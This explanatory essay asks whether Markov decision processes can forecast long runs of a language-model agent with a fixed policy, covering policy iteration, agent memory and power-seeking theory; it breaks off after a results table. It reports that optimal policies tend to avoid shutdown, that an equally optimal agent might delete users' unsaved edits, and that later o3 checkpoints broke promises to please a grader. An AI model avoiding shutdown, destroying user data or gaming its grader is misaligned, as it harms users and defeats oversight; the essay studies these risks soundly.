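# Can Markov decision processes predict how an AI agent with a fixed policy behaves over long runs?

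## Markov decision processes and what it means to fix a policy

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step when outcomes are uncertain. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action. It then receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. MDPs came out of operations research in the 1950s. They are now the usual framework for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves its behaviour through trial and reward. People also use them in ecology, economics and health care.

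Most MDP theory concerns the best way to act. Its classic algorithm, policy iteration, provably finds an optimal rule of behaviour. Someone who already runs an AI agent usually wants to know instead what it will do over hundreds or thousands of steps, including how often it will finish the job and whether it becomes more likely to fail as the run goes on. The agent is a language model inside a program that lets it execute commands and keep notes. Training has ended, so the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay the same, while the text the model reads and the notes it keeps go on changing. Whether MDP theory can predict the agent's behaviour depends largely on what one counts as the state and what one counts as fixed.

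### States, actions and the Markov property

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives the standard definition for the finite case. An MDP consists of:

- a finite set of states and a finite set of actions;
- transition probabilities P(s, a, s′), the chance of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s;
- rewards r(s, a, s′), one number for each such move;
- a starting distribution, which gives the chance of beginning in each state.

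A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, joins the list when later rewards should count for less than early ones.

The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability distribution of the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the process reached the current state. Whether this Markov property holds depends on how the modeler defines the state. In a card game without reshuffling, a state that includes only the cards on the table lacks the property, because the cards already gone affect what comes next. The property holds if the state also includes a list of the played cards.

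Now take an agent whose job is to repair a faulty program. An observer sorts its situation into four states. It is On track when its current line of attack could still lead to a fix, and Stuck when it keeps trying things that do not work. Success and Failure are absorbing states, which means that the process never leaves them. When On track, the agent can work fast or carefully. When Stuck, it can push on with the same approach or restart from a clean copy. The chances for the next step, which are illustrative and come from no real system, are these:

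| State | Action | On track | Stuck | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On track | fast | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 |
| On track | careful | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Stuck | push on | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Stuck | restart | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.05 |

The run starts On track. The agent earns a reward of 1 on reaching Success and nothing otherwise. Fast work is more likely to finish at the next step, but it is also five times as likely to leave the agent stuck, and the run can end in Failure only from Stuck.

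### Policies

A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Grand-Clément starts with the most general kind, a history-dependent policy, which may depend on every state and action so far. An example for the repair agent is "push on the first two times you get stuck, and restart after that". A time-dependent policy (Grand-Clément's term is "Markovian") depends only on the current state and the step number, as in "work carefully for twenty steps, then fast". A stationary policy depends only on the current state. It may still involve chance. For example, tossing a coin to choose between fast and careful at every step is stationary because the probabilities stay the same. A stationary policy that always picks the same action in the same state is also deterministic. The repair agent has four of these, one for each pairing of an On track action with a Stuck action.

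Each class contains the simpler ones, so every stationary policy is also a history-dependent policy that happens to ignore the history. Grand-Clément remarks that history-dependent policies can be hard to store and deploy, because in the worst case the decision maker has to keep a record of everything. A language model that reads back over its own transcript comes close to doing this, as far as its context window allows. (The context window is the limited stretch of text the model can read when it produces its next output.)

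A fixed policy is a rule that no longer changes, but it need not be stationary, because the rule can call for different actions in the same state at different times. An agent that always follows the rule "restart from the third time onward" will behave differently late in a run than early on. Someone who watched only the labels On track and Stuck might well conclude that the agent had changed.

### Three ways to add up rewards

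The value of a state under a policy is the expected total reward from that state onward when the agent follows the policy. Over an endless run, "total" needs some care. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, compare the main options. Write r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on for the rewards at successive steps, and E for the expected value:

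- total reward: E[r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …]
- discounted reward: E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]
- average reward: the limit of E[r₀ + … + r_{T−1}] / T as the number of steps T grows

The plain total can be infinite, which is why the other two exist. The repair agent receives at most one unit of reward per run, so its total is always finite, and the expected total is the probability of ending in Success. The average is useless for comparing this agent's policies because one unit of reward averaged over an endless run is zero under every policy. The average suits agents that work on an endless stream of tasks.

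Discounted reward depends on both the chance of success and how soon it comes. With γ = 0.99, a success that arrives after fifty earlier steps counts for 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, of its undiscounted value. Dewanto and Gallagher explain that γ can also be read as the probability that the run continues after each step. If an outside event stops the run with probability 1 − γ at each step, whatever the agent is doing, the expected total reward up to that stop exactly equals the expected discounted reward. So γ = 0.99 corresponds to a 1% chance of stopping at each step and an expected run length of 100 steps. They warn that this reading may be inaccurate when the chance of stopping depends on the state or the action. This applies to the repair agent, which can fail only when Stuck and is more likely to fail if it pushes on, so its model needs a separate Failure state instead of accounting for failure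 through γ.

### What remains once the policy is fixed

An MDP leaves one thing open at each step, the action. A stationary policy closes it. If the agent is in state s, it picks action a with probability π(s, a) and then moves to s′ with probability P(s, a, s′). Summing over the actions gives the overall chance of the move:

L(s, s′) = Σₐ π(s, a) P(s, a, s′)

The numbers L(s, s′) define a Markov chain, a random process with the Markov property and no choices left to make. If the repair agent chooses between fast and careful by tossing a fair coin, then from On track it reaches Success with probability 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.08, becomes Stuck with probability 0.03 and stays On track with probability 0.89. The same calculation for Stuck completes a table of transition probabilities, which one can use to compute the probability of being in each state at any later step.

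A time-dependent policy gives a chain whose table changes from step to step. A history-dependent policy may not give a table over these states at all, because two runs that are both in Stuck may have different probabilities for the next state. Calculation is harder without such a table, but as Grand-Clément notes, any policy together with the transition probabilities still determines a distribution over entire trajectories.

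The formula for L includes neither the reward nor the discount factor, because predicting an agent's behaviour is a different task from optimising it. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (2013) therefore distinguishes a Markov decision process, which describes how an agent interacts with a random environment, from a Markov decision *problem*, which adds a criterion of performance. A process, a policy and a starting state determine the probability of every trajectory. The criterion is needed only to say which trajectories are good, or to look for a policy that produces more of the good ones.

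The contrast survives even when the quantity to predict is itself a value. For a fixed stationary policy π, the values satisfy

v(s) = Σₐ π(s, a) Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)]

with one such equation for each state. These equations are linear, and Grand-Clément shows that inverting a single matrix solves them. To find the best achievable values, one replaces the average over actions with a maximum:

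v(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)]

The second equation no longer includes the agent's actual policy. It describes an ideal agent for the given reward, and a real agent may be far from it. In the repair example, restarting is better than pushing on because it is more likely to put the agent back On track and less likely to end in Failure, so no optimal policy would push on. If an agent pushes on anyway, its operator would still want to know what is likely to happen.

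Optimising and forecasting also require different information. An optimiser needs to know the consequences of every available action, including those the agent never takes. A forecaster can ignore the untaken actions but must know the policy π. Nobody has π as a table for a language model, so one can only estimate it by running the model and counting the actions it takes in each state. A forecaster may also want more than an expected value, since the chance that a run is still going after 500 steps, or that it fails after a long stretch of apparent progress, may matter more to an operator than the average reward.

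### A deployed agent as a loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI works. The program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the local machine and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final message, which can take hundreds of tool calls for a single user request.

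Every request to the model in Codex is stateless. The harness resends the conversation each time, so the past can influence the next output only through the contents of the request and any changes the agent has made on the machine. The prompt therefore grows until it passes a set length, when the harness compacts it by replacing the full conversation with a shorter list of items. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report on the AI company MiniMax's models, describes a simpler method used for three of its search benchmarks, in which the harness dropped all earlier replies and tool outputs once they filled more than 30% of the maximum context. Both methods change the model's input abruptly, even though the program under repair has not changed.

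Many agents also have an external memory outside the context window, made up of files, notes or databases that the agent writes and later reads. *Rosetta Memory* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting loop. At step t, the agent receives an observation and reads relevant text from its memory bank. The model samples an action given both. The agent then writes a new entry summarising the observation and the action, and the enlarged bank carries over to step t + 1. Real systems vary. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey, notes that some agents consult their memory only once, at the start of a task, and others throughout. Memory systems may also merge entries, resolve conflicts between them or discard some, and the bank may already hold material from earlier tasks when a run begins.

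During a run, the agent's weights stay constant, and ordinarily so do its standing instructions and harness code. The context changes at every step, the external memory changes whenever the agent writes to it, and the environment changes whenever the agent or somebody else edits a file. The distinction between fixed and changing parts is not perfectly sharp, because outside tool servers can change the list of tools they offer during a conversation, as Bolin mentions.

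Changes outside an agent's model weights can make a large difference to its results. *Memento-Skills* (Memento-Team, 2026) notes that most language-model agents run with frozen weights because continual retraining costs too much. Its system also keeps the weights frozen, but lets the agent rewrite a library of skills, which are folders of instructions and code that the model reads before acting. Compared with a static baseline, test accuracy rose by 13.7 percentage points on GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, and by 20.8 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. These gains show that an agent's behaviour can change while its weights stay frozen, but they were measured on question sets and do not establish how one long unattended run would go.

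### The full state and the visible state

Researchers disagree about what belongs in the state of a language-model agent. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* treats the content of the context window as the state and everything outside the model, including memory access and the harness, as the environment. In *Represented but Not Used* (2026), a study of how language models choose actions, the model bases its decisions on the current observation and the interaction history, but cannot see the true state of the environment. This makes the task a partially observable MDP (POMDP). *AtomMem* (2026) defines a global state that includes both the external environment and the memory, and lets the agent see only part of each. The survey *From Storage to Experience* (2026) similarly distinguishes the whole memory store from the part the agent retrieves at a given step.

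MiniMax's choice is convenient for training because each pair of context and output can serve as one training example, but it omits information needed for long-run prediction. Suppose the repair agent saved a faulty script forty steps ago, and compaction has since removed every mention of it from the context. The script is still on the disk and will affect the result when the agent next runs the test suite. Two runs with identical contexts can therefore have different probabilities for what happens next, so the context alone lacks the Markov property.

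The full state is everything that affects what happens next, including the environment, the agent's context and its external memory. If the harness counts failed attempts and aborts after ten, that counter is also part of the full state. The full state satisfies the Markov property more or less by definition, but nobody can list all its possible values, and a long run may never repeat one.

The visible state is the coarser description that an observer records. On track and Stuck are visible states, and each covers many full states. An agent may be Stuck for the first time with an empty notes file, or Stuck for the sixth time with notes that describe five failed patches or recommend a sixth attempt along the same lines. The repair agent's probability table gives the same 0.20 chance of getting back On track by pushing on in all these cases. The table treats the visible state as if it had the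 Markov property, which is an empirical assumption that may be false for a real agent.

There are four main views on how well Markov decision process theory predicts an agent's long-run behaviour. The first is that optimality theory predicts how trained agents behave, because training pushes them toward the best policy. The second treats an agent with a fixed policy as a Markov chain, so its long-run behaviour can be computed. The third counts memory and context as part of the state and applies the theory to that larger state. The fourth is that memory makes the state too large and too hidden for useful predictions. These views mainly disagree about whether the risk of failure stays constant during a run, how to tell whether the visible state is enough to predict behaviour, and whether an agent with frozen weights keeps the same policy.

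## What policy iteration guarantees

Policy iteration finds an optimal policy for a finite MDP by alternately computing the value of the current policy and switching to any actions that are better according to that value. Ronald Howard published the method in his 1960 book *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes*. The method provably always stops, and no policy has a higher value than the one it stops at.

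### The algorithm

Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, describe Howard's version, which in the notation used so far goes as follows:

1. Start with any stationary deterministic policy π.
2. Compute its value v(s) in every state by solving the linear equations for a fixed policy.
3. For every state s and action a, compute q(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)].
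4. In every state, switch to the action with the largest q(s, a). If the current action ties for the largest, keep it.
5. If no action changed, stop. Otherwise go back to step 2 with the new policy.

The number q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a once in state s and following π from then on. The difference g(s, a) = q(s, a) − v(s) is the gain of the action. The policy's own actions have a gain of zero. Fearnley (2010), in *Exponential Lower Bounds For Policy Iteration*, calls an action with a positive gain switchable and points out that switching any selection of these actions gives a better policy. Howard's greedy rule switches in every state that has a switchable action.

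### Why each round improves the policy or stops

The improvement step may look suspect at first. A gain measures what happens if the agent deviates from π once and then goes back to it, whereas the new policy deviates every time, and possibly in several states. The performance difference lemma closes this gap. Let v be the value of the old policy and v′ the value of the new one. Write g(x) for the gain, measured against the old values, of the action that the new policy takes in state x. Then

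v′(s) − v(s) = Σₓ N(s, x) g(x)

where N(s, x) is the expected number of visits to x when the agent starts in s and follows the new policy, with a visit at step k counting as γᵏ. Post and Ye (2012), in *The simplex method is strongly polynomial for deterministic Markov decision processes*, prove the same identity summed over all starting states.

The lemma can be proved with an agent that follows the new policy for k steps and the old policy from then on. Its value is v when k = 0 and approaches v′ as k grows. An agent that switches after k steps and one that switches after k + 1 behave identically for the first k steps, so they reach each state with the same probability. At the next step, the first takes the old action and the second takes the new one, after which both follow the old policy. Their values therefore differ by the expected gain at that step, scaled by γᵏ. Adding up these differences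 over all k gives the lemma.

The greedy rule never picks an action with a negative gain, so no state's value can fall. If a state x has a positive gain, its value rises by at least g(x), because a run that starts in x visits x at least once. So each round that changes the policy makes it strictly better, and the algorithm never returns to an earlier policy. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, so the algorithm must stop.

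When policy iteration stops, no action in any state has a positive gain. The step-by-step argument still applies when the final policy is compared with any other policy, including one that depends on the whole history. Every difference in the sum is now zero or negative, so the other policy cannot do better from any state. The search can therefore ignore policies with memory. If the repair agent's probability table is right, the agent cannot do better by counting how often it has been stuck.

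### The repair agent

Let γ = 1, so that the repair agent's value is its probability of success. The proof needs the sum of rewards to converge. A γ below 1 ensures this, and without discounting it is enough that the run ends. *A unified worst case for classical simplex and policy iteration pivot rules* (Disser and Mosis, 2023) states the condition as reaching a final state with probability one from every starting state. Every policy of the repair agent meets this condition if we treat Success and Failure as a single final state once the agent has collected its reward.

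Start with "fast, push on", the policy that works fast when On track and pushes on when Stuck. Its values satisfy

v(On track) = 0.85 v(On track) + 0.05 v(Stuck) + 0.10

v(Stuck) = 0.20 v(On track) + 0.60 v(Stuck)

In the second equation, v(Stuck) is half of v(On track). Substituting that into the first gives v(On track) = 0.8 and v(Stuck) = 0.4. The table shows q for all four actions, first under this policy and then under the one that replaces it.

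| State | Action | q under "fast, push on" | q under "careful, restart" |
|---|---|---|---|
| On track | fast | 0.800 | 0.982 |
| On track | careful | 0.808 | 0.985 |
| Stuck | push on | 0.400 | 0.734 |
| Stuck | restart | 0.580 | 0.896 |

Careful work scores 0.008 higher than fast work, and restarting scores 0.18 higher than pushing on, so the algorithm switches both actions. The new policy has values 66/67 (about 0.985) and 60/67 (about 0.896). In the last column, neither fast work nor pushing on improves on the current action, so the algorithm stops with the optimal policy, which still fails in one run out of 67.

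The lemma also shows where the improvement came from. Under the new policy, a run visits On track about 16.4 times and Stuck about 0.3 times on average. Careful work gains 0.008 per visit to On track, so it contributes 16.4 × 0.008, or about 0.13. Restarting gains 0.18 per visit to Stuck, but contributes only 0.3 × 0.18, or about 0.05. Over a long run, a small gain per visit can add more than a large one if the agent visits that state much more often. Together, the two contributions make up the rise from 0.8 to 0.985.

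### How many rounds it takes

The proof shows that policy iteration never repeats a policy, but the number of policies can be enormous. Fifty states with two actions each already allow about 10¹⁵. For n states with k actions each, Mansour and Singh's *On the Complexity of Policy Iteration* (2013) gives an upper bound of order kⁿ/n rounds, which is only a factor of n below the number of policies. The method works well in practice. For discounted problems with a fixed discount factor, Ye's *The Simplex and Policy-Iteration Methods Are Strongly Polynomial* (2011) proves that the number of arithmetic operations is at most a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, however many digits the probabilities and rewards have. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick, and then Scherrer, sharpened Ye's bound on the number of rounds to order m/(1−γ) · log(1/(1−γ)), where m is the number of state-action pairs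 and γ is the discount factor, as Graur, Sidford and Tu recount in *Randomization for Faster Exact Optimization of Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026). The factor that multiplies m is about 460 for γ = 0.99 and about 92,000 for γ = 0.9999.

Without discounting, greedy policy iteration can take exponentially many iterations. Fearnley built MDPs on which it imitates a binary counter, passing through at least one policy for each of the 2ⁿ settings of n bits. The result holds for both total and average reward. In September 2026 Zhong and Ye found exponential examples for discounted problems, with no randomness and at most two actions per state. These do not contradict Ye's theorem, because their discount factor gets exponentially close to 1 as the number of states grows. Fearnley's construction has similarly long horizons, since one of its actions takes more than 2ⁿ steps on average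 to reach its destination. Ye's theorem extends to undiscounted problems in which runs end fast enough under every policy. The repair agent's problem meets this condition, because the chance that a run is still going eventually shrinks by about 6% or more per step.

All these results assume the probability table is exact. In a robust MDP, each row of the table can instead vary within some set around its estimate, and a policy's score is its worst case. Suppose every nonzero probability in the repair example could be off by 0.01 in either direction. In the worst case, "careful, restart" succeeds with probability 0.958 instead of 0.985, so its failure rate nearly triples. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) proves that a robust form of policy iteration is strongly polynomial for this kind of entry-by-entry error,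 again with a fixed discount factor. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) extends the result to several other ways of measuring the error.

### The linear-programming result of November 2026

One can also solve an MDP without policy iteration, by writing it as a linear program: a problem of minimising or maximising a linear expression subject to linear constraints. In the form that Post and Ye give, the unknowns are the values v(s). The task is to make their sum as small as possible while keeping

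v(s) ≥ Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)]

for every state and action. The repair agent's program has two unknowns and four constraints. Its solution is again 66/67 and 60/67, and the constraints for careful work and restarting hold with equality, which identifies them as the optimal actions. The simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs, corresponds to a policy iteration that changes one action at a time. With the rule of always taking the largest gain, it would switch the repair agent to restarting first, recompute the values, and only then switch to careful work.

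Whether every linear program has a strongly polynomial algorithm was a major open problem in optimisation. Dadush, Koh and colleagues (2026) listed it as open in *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* on October 20, 2026. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI released such an algorithm on November 24. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that earlier methods ran in polynomial time but were not strongly polynomial, because the number of operations could grow with the number of digits in the data.

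For MDPs, the new result removes the requirement that the discount factor γ be fixed. In the linear program, γ is part of the coefficients, so the bound on the number of operations no longer depends on how close γ is to 1. The result also applies to robust MDPs. Zhong and Ye had shown in their October paper how to turn a broad class of them, at a fixed discount factor, into a single linear program of polynomial size, so a strongly polynomial algorithm now exists for that whole class.

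The result does not make Howard's algorithm faster, and there are still examples on which it takes exponential time. The result also does little to help predict a language-model agent, because the linear program needs one unknown per state and every transition probability, and nobody can write these down for such an agent.

### When the values are only approximate

When a problem is too large to compute values exactly, approximate policy iteration runs the same loop with estimates. The guarantee is much weaker, because a round can lower the value of a state, which cannot happen with exact values. Suppose every estimated value is within ε of the truth. Each q(s, a) is then off by at most γε, so the action that looks best may be worse than the best one by up to 2γε. The gains in the new policy can therefore be as low as −2γε. The visit counts in the performance difference lemma add up to 1/(1−γ),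 so a single round can lower the value of a state by as much as 2γε/(1−γ).

The damage does not grow without limit. Let D be the largest amount by which any state's value falls short of optimal. A perfect improvement step would shrink the shortfall to at most γD, and the errors add at most 2γε/(1−γ), so

D after the next round ≤ γD + 2γε/(1−γ)

Over many rounds the right-hand side settles at 2γε/(1−γ)², which bounds the final loss.

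With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 198. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 1/(1−γ) = 100, so the bound excludes no possible loss. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, the estimates would have to be within about 0.00005 of the truth in every state. With a shorter horizon (γ = 0.9) and the same ε, the bound is 1.8, out of a maximum value of 10. The guarantee is therefore weakest for long horizons, where an operator would most want it. The bound covers the worst possible pattern of errors, and actual losses are often far smaller.

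Approximate policy iteration may also never settle on one policy. Suppose the repair agent follows "careful, restart" and estimates its values from its own runs. It rarely gets stuck, so it has little data about Stuck, and its estimate of Stuck's value might be 0.08 too high. This error makes fast work look very slightly better than careful work, so the next policy is "fast, restart", which visits Stuck nearly three times as often per run. If the extra data corrects the estimate, careful work looks better again and the algorithm switches back to the policy that produces little data about Stuck.

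This is policy oscillation, in which the true probability of success moves back and forth between about 0.985 and 0.957 and the stopping test may never succeed. The loss in performance is small in this example, but in a larger problem the policies in the cycle may differ more, and the one in use when someone stops training may not be the best of them.

### Which conditions the training of a language-model agent meets

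Training a language-model agent by reinforcement learning has something in common with policy iteration. The developer samples runs, scores them, and adjusts the weights so that outputs from high-scoring runs become more likely. Howard's theorem rests on four conditions, though, and this kind of training hardly meets any of them:

- The MDP is finite and its probabilities are known. Finiteness does hold, in a literal sense. A model with 100,000 possible tokens (the units of text it reads and writes) and a window of 100,000 tokens has a finite number of full contexts, namely 10⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. The transition probabilities are another matter, because they include how a test suite, a website or a user will respond, and training can only sample these.
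- The agent observes the state. It sees its context, which may leave out a file it changed forty steps ago. Counting the context and memory as part of the state goes some way toward repairing this on paper. When relevant facts stay hidden, a switch that looks like an improvement may make the policy worse.
- Evaluation is exact. Training relies on a limited number of runs. Even if the developer ran "careful, restart" 1,000 times, the estimated success rate would have a standard error of about 0.004, which is larger than the gap of 0.003 between careful and fast work in the last column of the table above.
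- Improvement happens at every state where it is possible. Howard's algorithm can change the action in one state and leave the others alone. A language model uses the same weights in every context, so an update that helps in one place may hurt in another, and contexts that never come up in training get no direct correction at all.

Average scores can understate the importance of the fourth condition. If training teaches the repair agent to work carefully but it still pushes on when Stuck, its success rate from the start rises from 0.8 to 12/13, or about 0.92. Once Stuck, however, it still succeeds less than half the time (6/13). Howard's algorithm would replace this policy in the next round because restarting has a positive gain, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee that the agent will ever make this improvement.

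So the theorem does not show that training ends at an optimal policy, though training may still reach one without a proof that it must. The performance difference lemma holds for any two policies defined on the full state, however they were produced. It therefore still correctly explains why one trained agent does better than another, even if nobody can measure all the terms.

### Rounds of improvement and steps of a run

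Even if training met all four conditions, the theorem would concern a different process from the one an operator watches. In policy iteration, the policy converges over rounds of improvement, whereas a deployed agent with a fixed policy moves from state to state with no improvement step, however long it runs.

If a developer stopped training at "fast, push on", the repair agent would succeed in 80% of its runs and fail in 20%. Assuming that nothing carries over between runs, the odds would be the same on its thousandth run as on its first. Whenever it got stuck it would push on, although restarting even once would raise its chance of success from 0.40 to 0.58. A proof that one more round of policy iteration would correct this habit doesn't help predict the agent's behavior if nobody runs that round.

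Howard's evaluation step still applies when the policy is fixed, because it computes the value of whatever policy the agent has, whether or not that policy is later improved.

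## The view that optimality theory predicts trained agents

Training a language model, unlike policy iteration, has not been proven to end at an optimal policy, but supporters of this view think they can predict an agent's behavior without such a proof. They argue that developers keep training, selecting and redesigning agents until they score well, so a capable agent will come to act much like the best-scoring policy, whatever goes on inside it. If so, an analyst who knows the task and the reward can work out the best policy, which is "careful, restart" for the repair agent, and expect the agent to follow it closely.

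On the strongest version of the view, one can predict an agent's action without knowing its goal if nearly every goal favours that action.

### Why most goals favour keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this idea into theorems about finite MDPs. A small graph illustrates the argument. An agent at Start can shut down and go to Off, or continue and go to Hub. From Hub it can go to A or B. Once in Off, A or B, it stays forever. Each state gives a fixed reward per step, and the agent maximises its average reward over an endless run, so the best policy leads to whichever of Off, A and B has the highest reward.

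Suppose the rewards for these three states are 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Off has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, and A or B has the highest in the other four. Continuing is therefore optimal for two thirds of these reward functions.

The general proof uses symmetry. If a reward function makes shutting down strictly best, swapping the rewards of Off and A gives A the highest reward, so continuing becomes best. Swapping the rewards of Off and B also makes continuing best. The two resulting reward functions are always different, because A has the highest reward in one and B in the other. Each reward function that favours shutting down therefore corresponds to two that favour continuing. With n places to stay instead of two, the ratio is n to 1.

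Turner and colleagues call the set of all rearrangements of a reward function its orbit. An action "tends to be optimal" if, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions favour it as favour the alternative. They prove that policies that maximise average reward tend to avoid ending up in any given resting state when others are available. Shutdown is usually a resting state, so these policies tend to avoid it.

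Their measure of power, written POWER, is roughly the best reward per step an agent could get from a state onward, averaged over many possible reward functions. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, Off has a POWER of 1/2. For a very patient agent, Hub has a POWER of 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two draws. An agent with γ = 0 would compare only the immediate rewards of Off and Hub, and each would be higher for half of the reward functions. The tendency to continue therefore depends on a long horizon.

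An action that leads to a state with more power is not always more likely to be optimal. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an example in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The first action is optimal with probability only 1/3, because the high-power state is a detour for most goals.

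A more serious limitation is that "most" means most rearrangements of a reward function. Developers do not choose rewards by shuffling numbers among states, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some of these rearrangements may be much more likely than others in practice.

### From optimal policies to trained agents

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, apply the symmetry argument to the goals a trained agent might have learned. They define the training-compatible goal set as all reward functions under which the trained agent's actions are optimal in every state it visited during training. They assume that the agent has learned one goal from this set, drawn uniformly at random.

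Regret is the amount by which an agent falls short of the best achievable performance. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent has zero regret with respect to the learned goal, both in training and in the new situation, rather than regret below some small bound. The agent may still do badly by the developer's reward in the new situation.

Suppose the agent reaches a new state where it can shut down or continue, and from which it can't reach any state seen in training. The training rewards don't constrain the rewards of the states ahead, so swapping those rewards keeps the goal in the training-compatible set. If rewards are nonnegative and the discount factor γ is high enough, at least n/(n+1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, where n is the number of reachable states that it can keep revisiting. In the small graph, n is 2, so the bound is two thirds, and any γ above 0.5 is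 high enough. With ten such states, the bound would be 10/11.

This result depends mostly on the assumption that goals are drawn uniformly. If training also teaches a habit that carries over to new situations, such as stopping when a user asks, then goals that favour shutdown may be much more common than they would be under a uniform draw.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do use a regret bound. Their agent receives a goal made up of a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach A, then B", and the number of sub-goals is the goal's depth. For every goal of depth n or less, they assume that

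P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best policy achieves it)

If δ is 0.1 and the best policy would achieve a goal 80% of the time, the agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The environment must be finite and fully observed, with fixed transition probabilities and every state reachable from every other. Under these assumptions, one can recover the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone. For a transition with true probability P, the error is at most

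√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible sub-goals and records which one it pursues. For example, one sub-goal might require that an action lead to a certain state at most 30 times in 100 tries, and the other that it lead there more than 30 times. A competent agent picks the likelier sub-goal. The method varies the cutoff to find where the agent's choice flips, and that cutoff is close to the true frequency.

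Suppose the repair agent started a new task after each Success or Failure, so that every state stayed reachable, and met the assumption with n = 101 and δ = 0.1. Fast work's 0.05 chance of getting stuck could then be recovered from the agent's policy to within about 0.03. For careful work, the chance is 0.01 and the error bound is about 0.015, larger than the probability itself. So an agent can satisfy the assumption even if its policy contains little information about rare events, which may decide how a long run ends.

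Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's assumption did not hold. The average error was still low, and it shrank roughly as 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. But Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, its policy need not contain any information about the transition probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to partially observed environments.

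The world-model theorem supports the first view only indirectly. It lets us infer facts about the environment from a policy, whereas a forecaster wants to infer the policy. The theorem makes it more plausible that a generally competent agent has the information it needs to plan well, but Richens and colleagues note that they did not prove the agent uses that information for planning.

### Equal reward, different behaviour

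Even an optimal agent may be hard to predict, because several policies can be optimal. Suppose the repair agent can restart by either moving the user's unsaved edits to a backup folder or deleting them before it makes a clean copy. Both options lead to On track, Stuck and Failure with the same probabilities as before, and the reward depends only on whether the program gets fixed.

"Careful, restart with backup" and "careful, restart with deletion" then have the same value, 66/67. Under either policy, a run gets stuck at least once with probability 0.01/0.07, or one in seven. The deletion policy therefore destroys the user's edits in one run out of seven, while the backup policy never does. Any mixture of the two is also optimal, so optimality theory is compatible with any deletion rate from zero to one in seven.

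Near-optimal agents can vary even more in how they behave. By the performance difference lemma, choosing badly in a state that the agent rarely visits lowers its average score only slightly. If a situation comes up in one run out of a thousand, an agent that always fails there when it could always have succeeded loses only 0.001 in average score. A benchmark with a few hundred tasks would probably not detect that difference.

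A defender can answer that the theory is only meant to predict behaviour that affects the reward, and that the developer could penalise deletion. This is a fair reply when the developer has thought of the problem, but an overseer often wants to predict behaviour that nobody thought to reward or penalise.

### What reward does in training

A second objection concerns how training works. After each sampled run, a simple policy-gradient method changes the weights θ in proportion to

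R × ∇ log π(a | s)

for each action a taken in a state s, where R is the reward that followed and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in weight space that makes the action more likely. A high reward strengthens whatever computation produced the action. The reward need not appear anywhere in the agent's input, and an action that the agent never tries gets no direct reinforcement, however much it would have paid.

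Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* concludes that such training will not generally produce a "reward optimizer", an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. Turner later limited the claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, which do not plan with a learned model of the environment. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern disputed the broader conclusion, arguing that reward is the target for a wide range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

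Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence on language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They studied checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that included no safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on synthetic documents. Some copies learned that the grader (the automated process that scores outputs) rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and others learned the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise.

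| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

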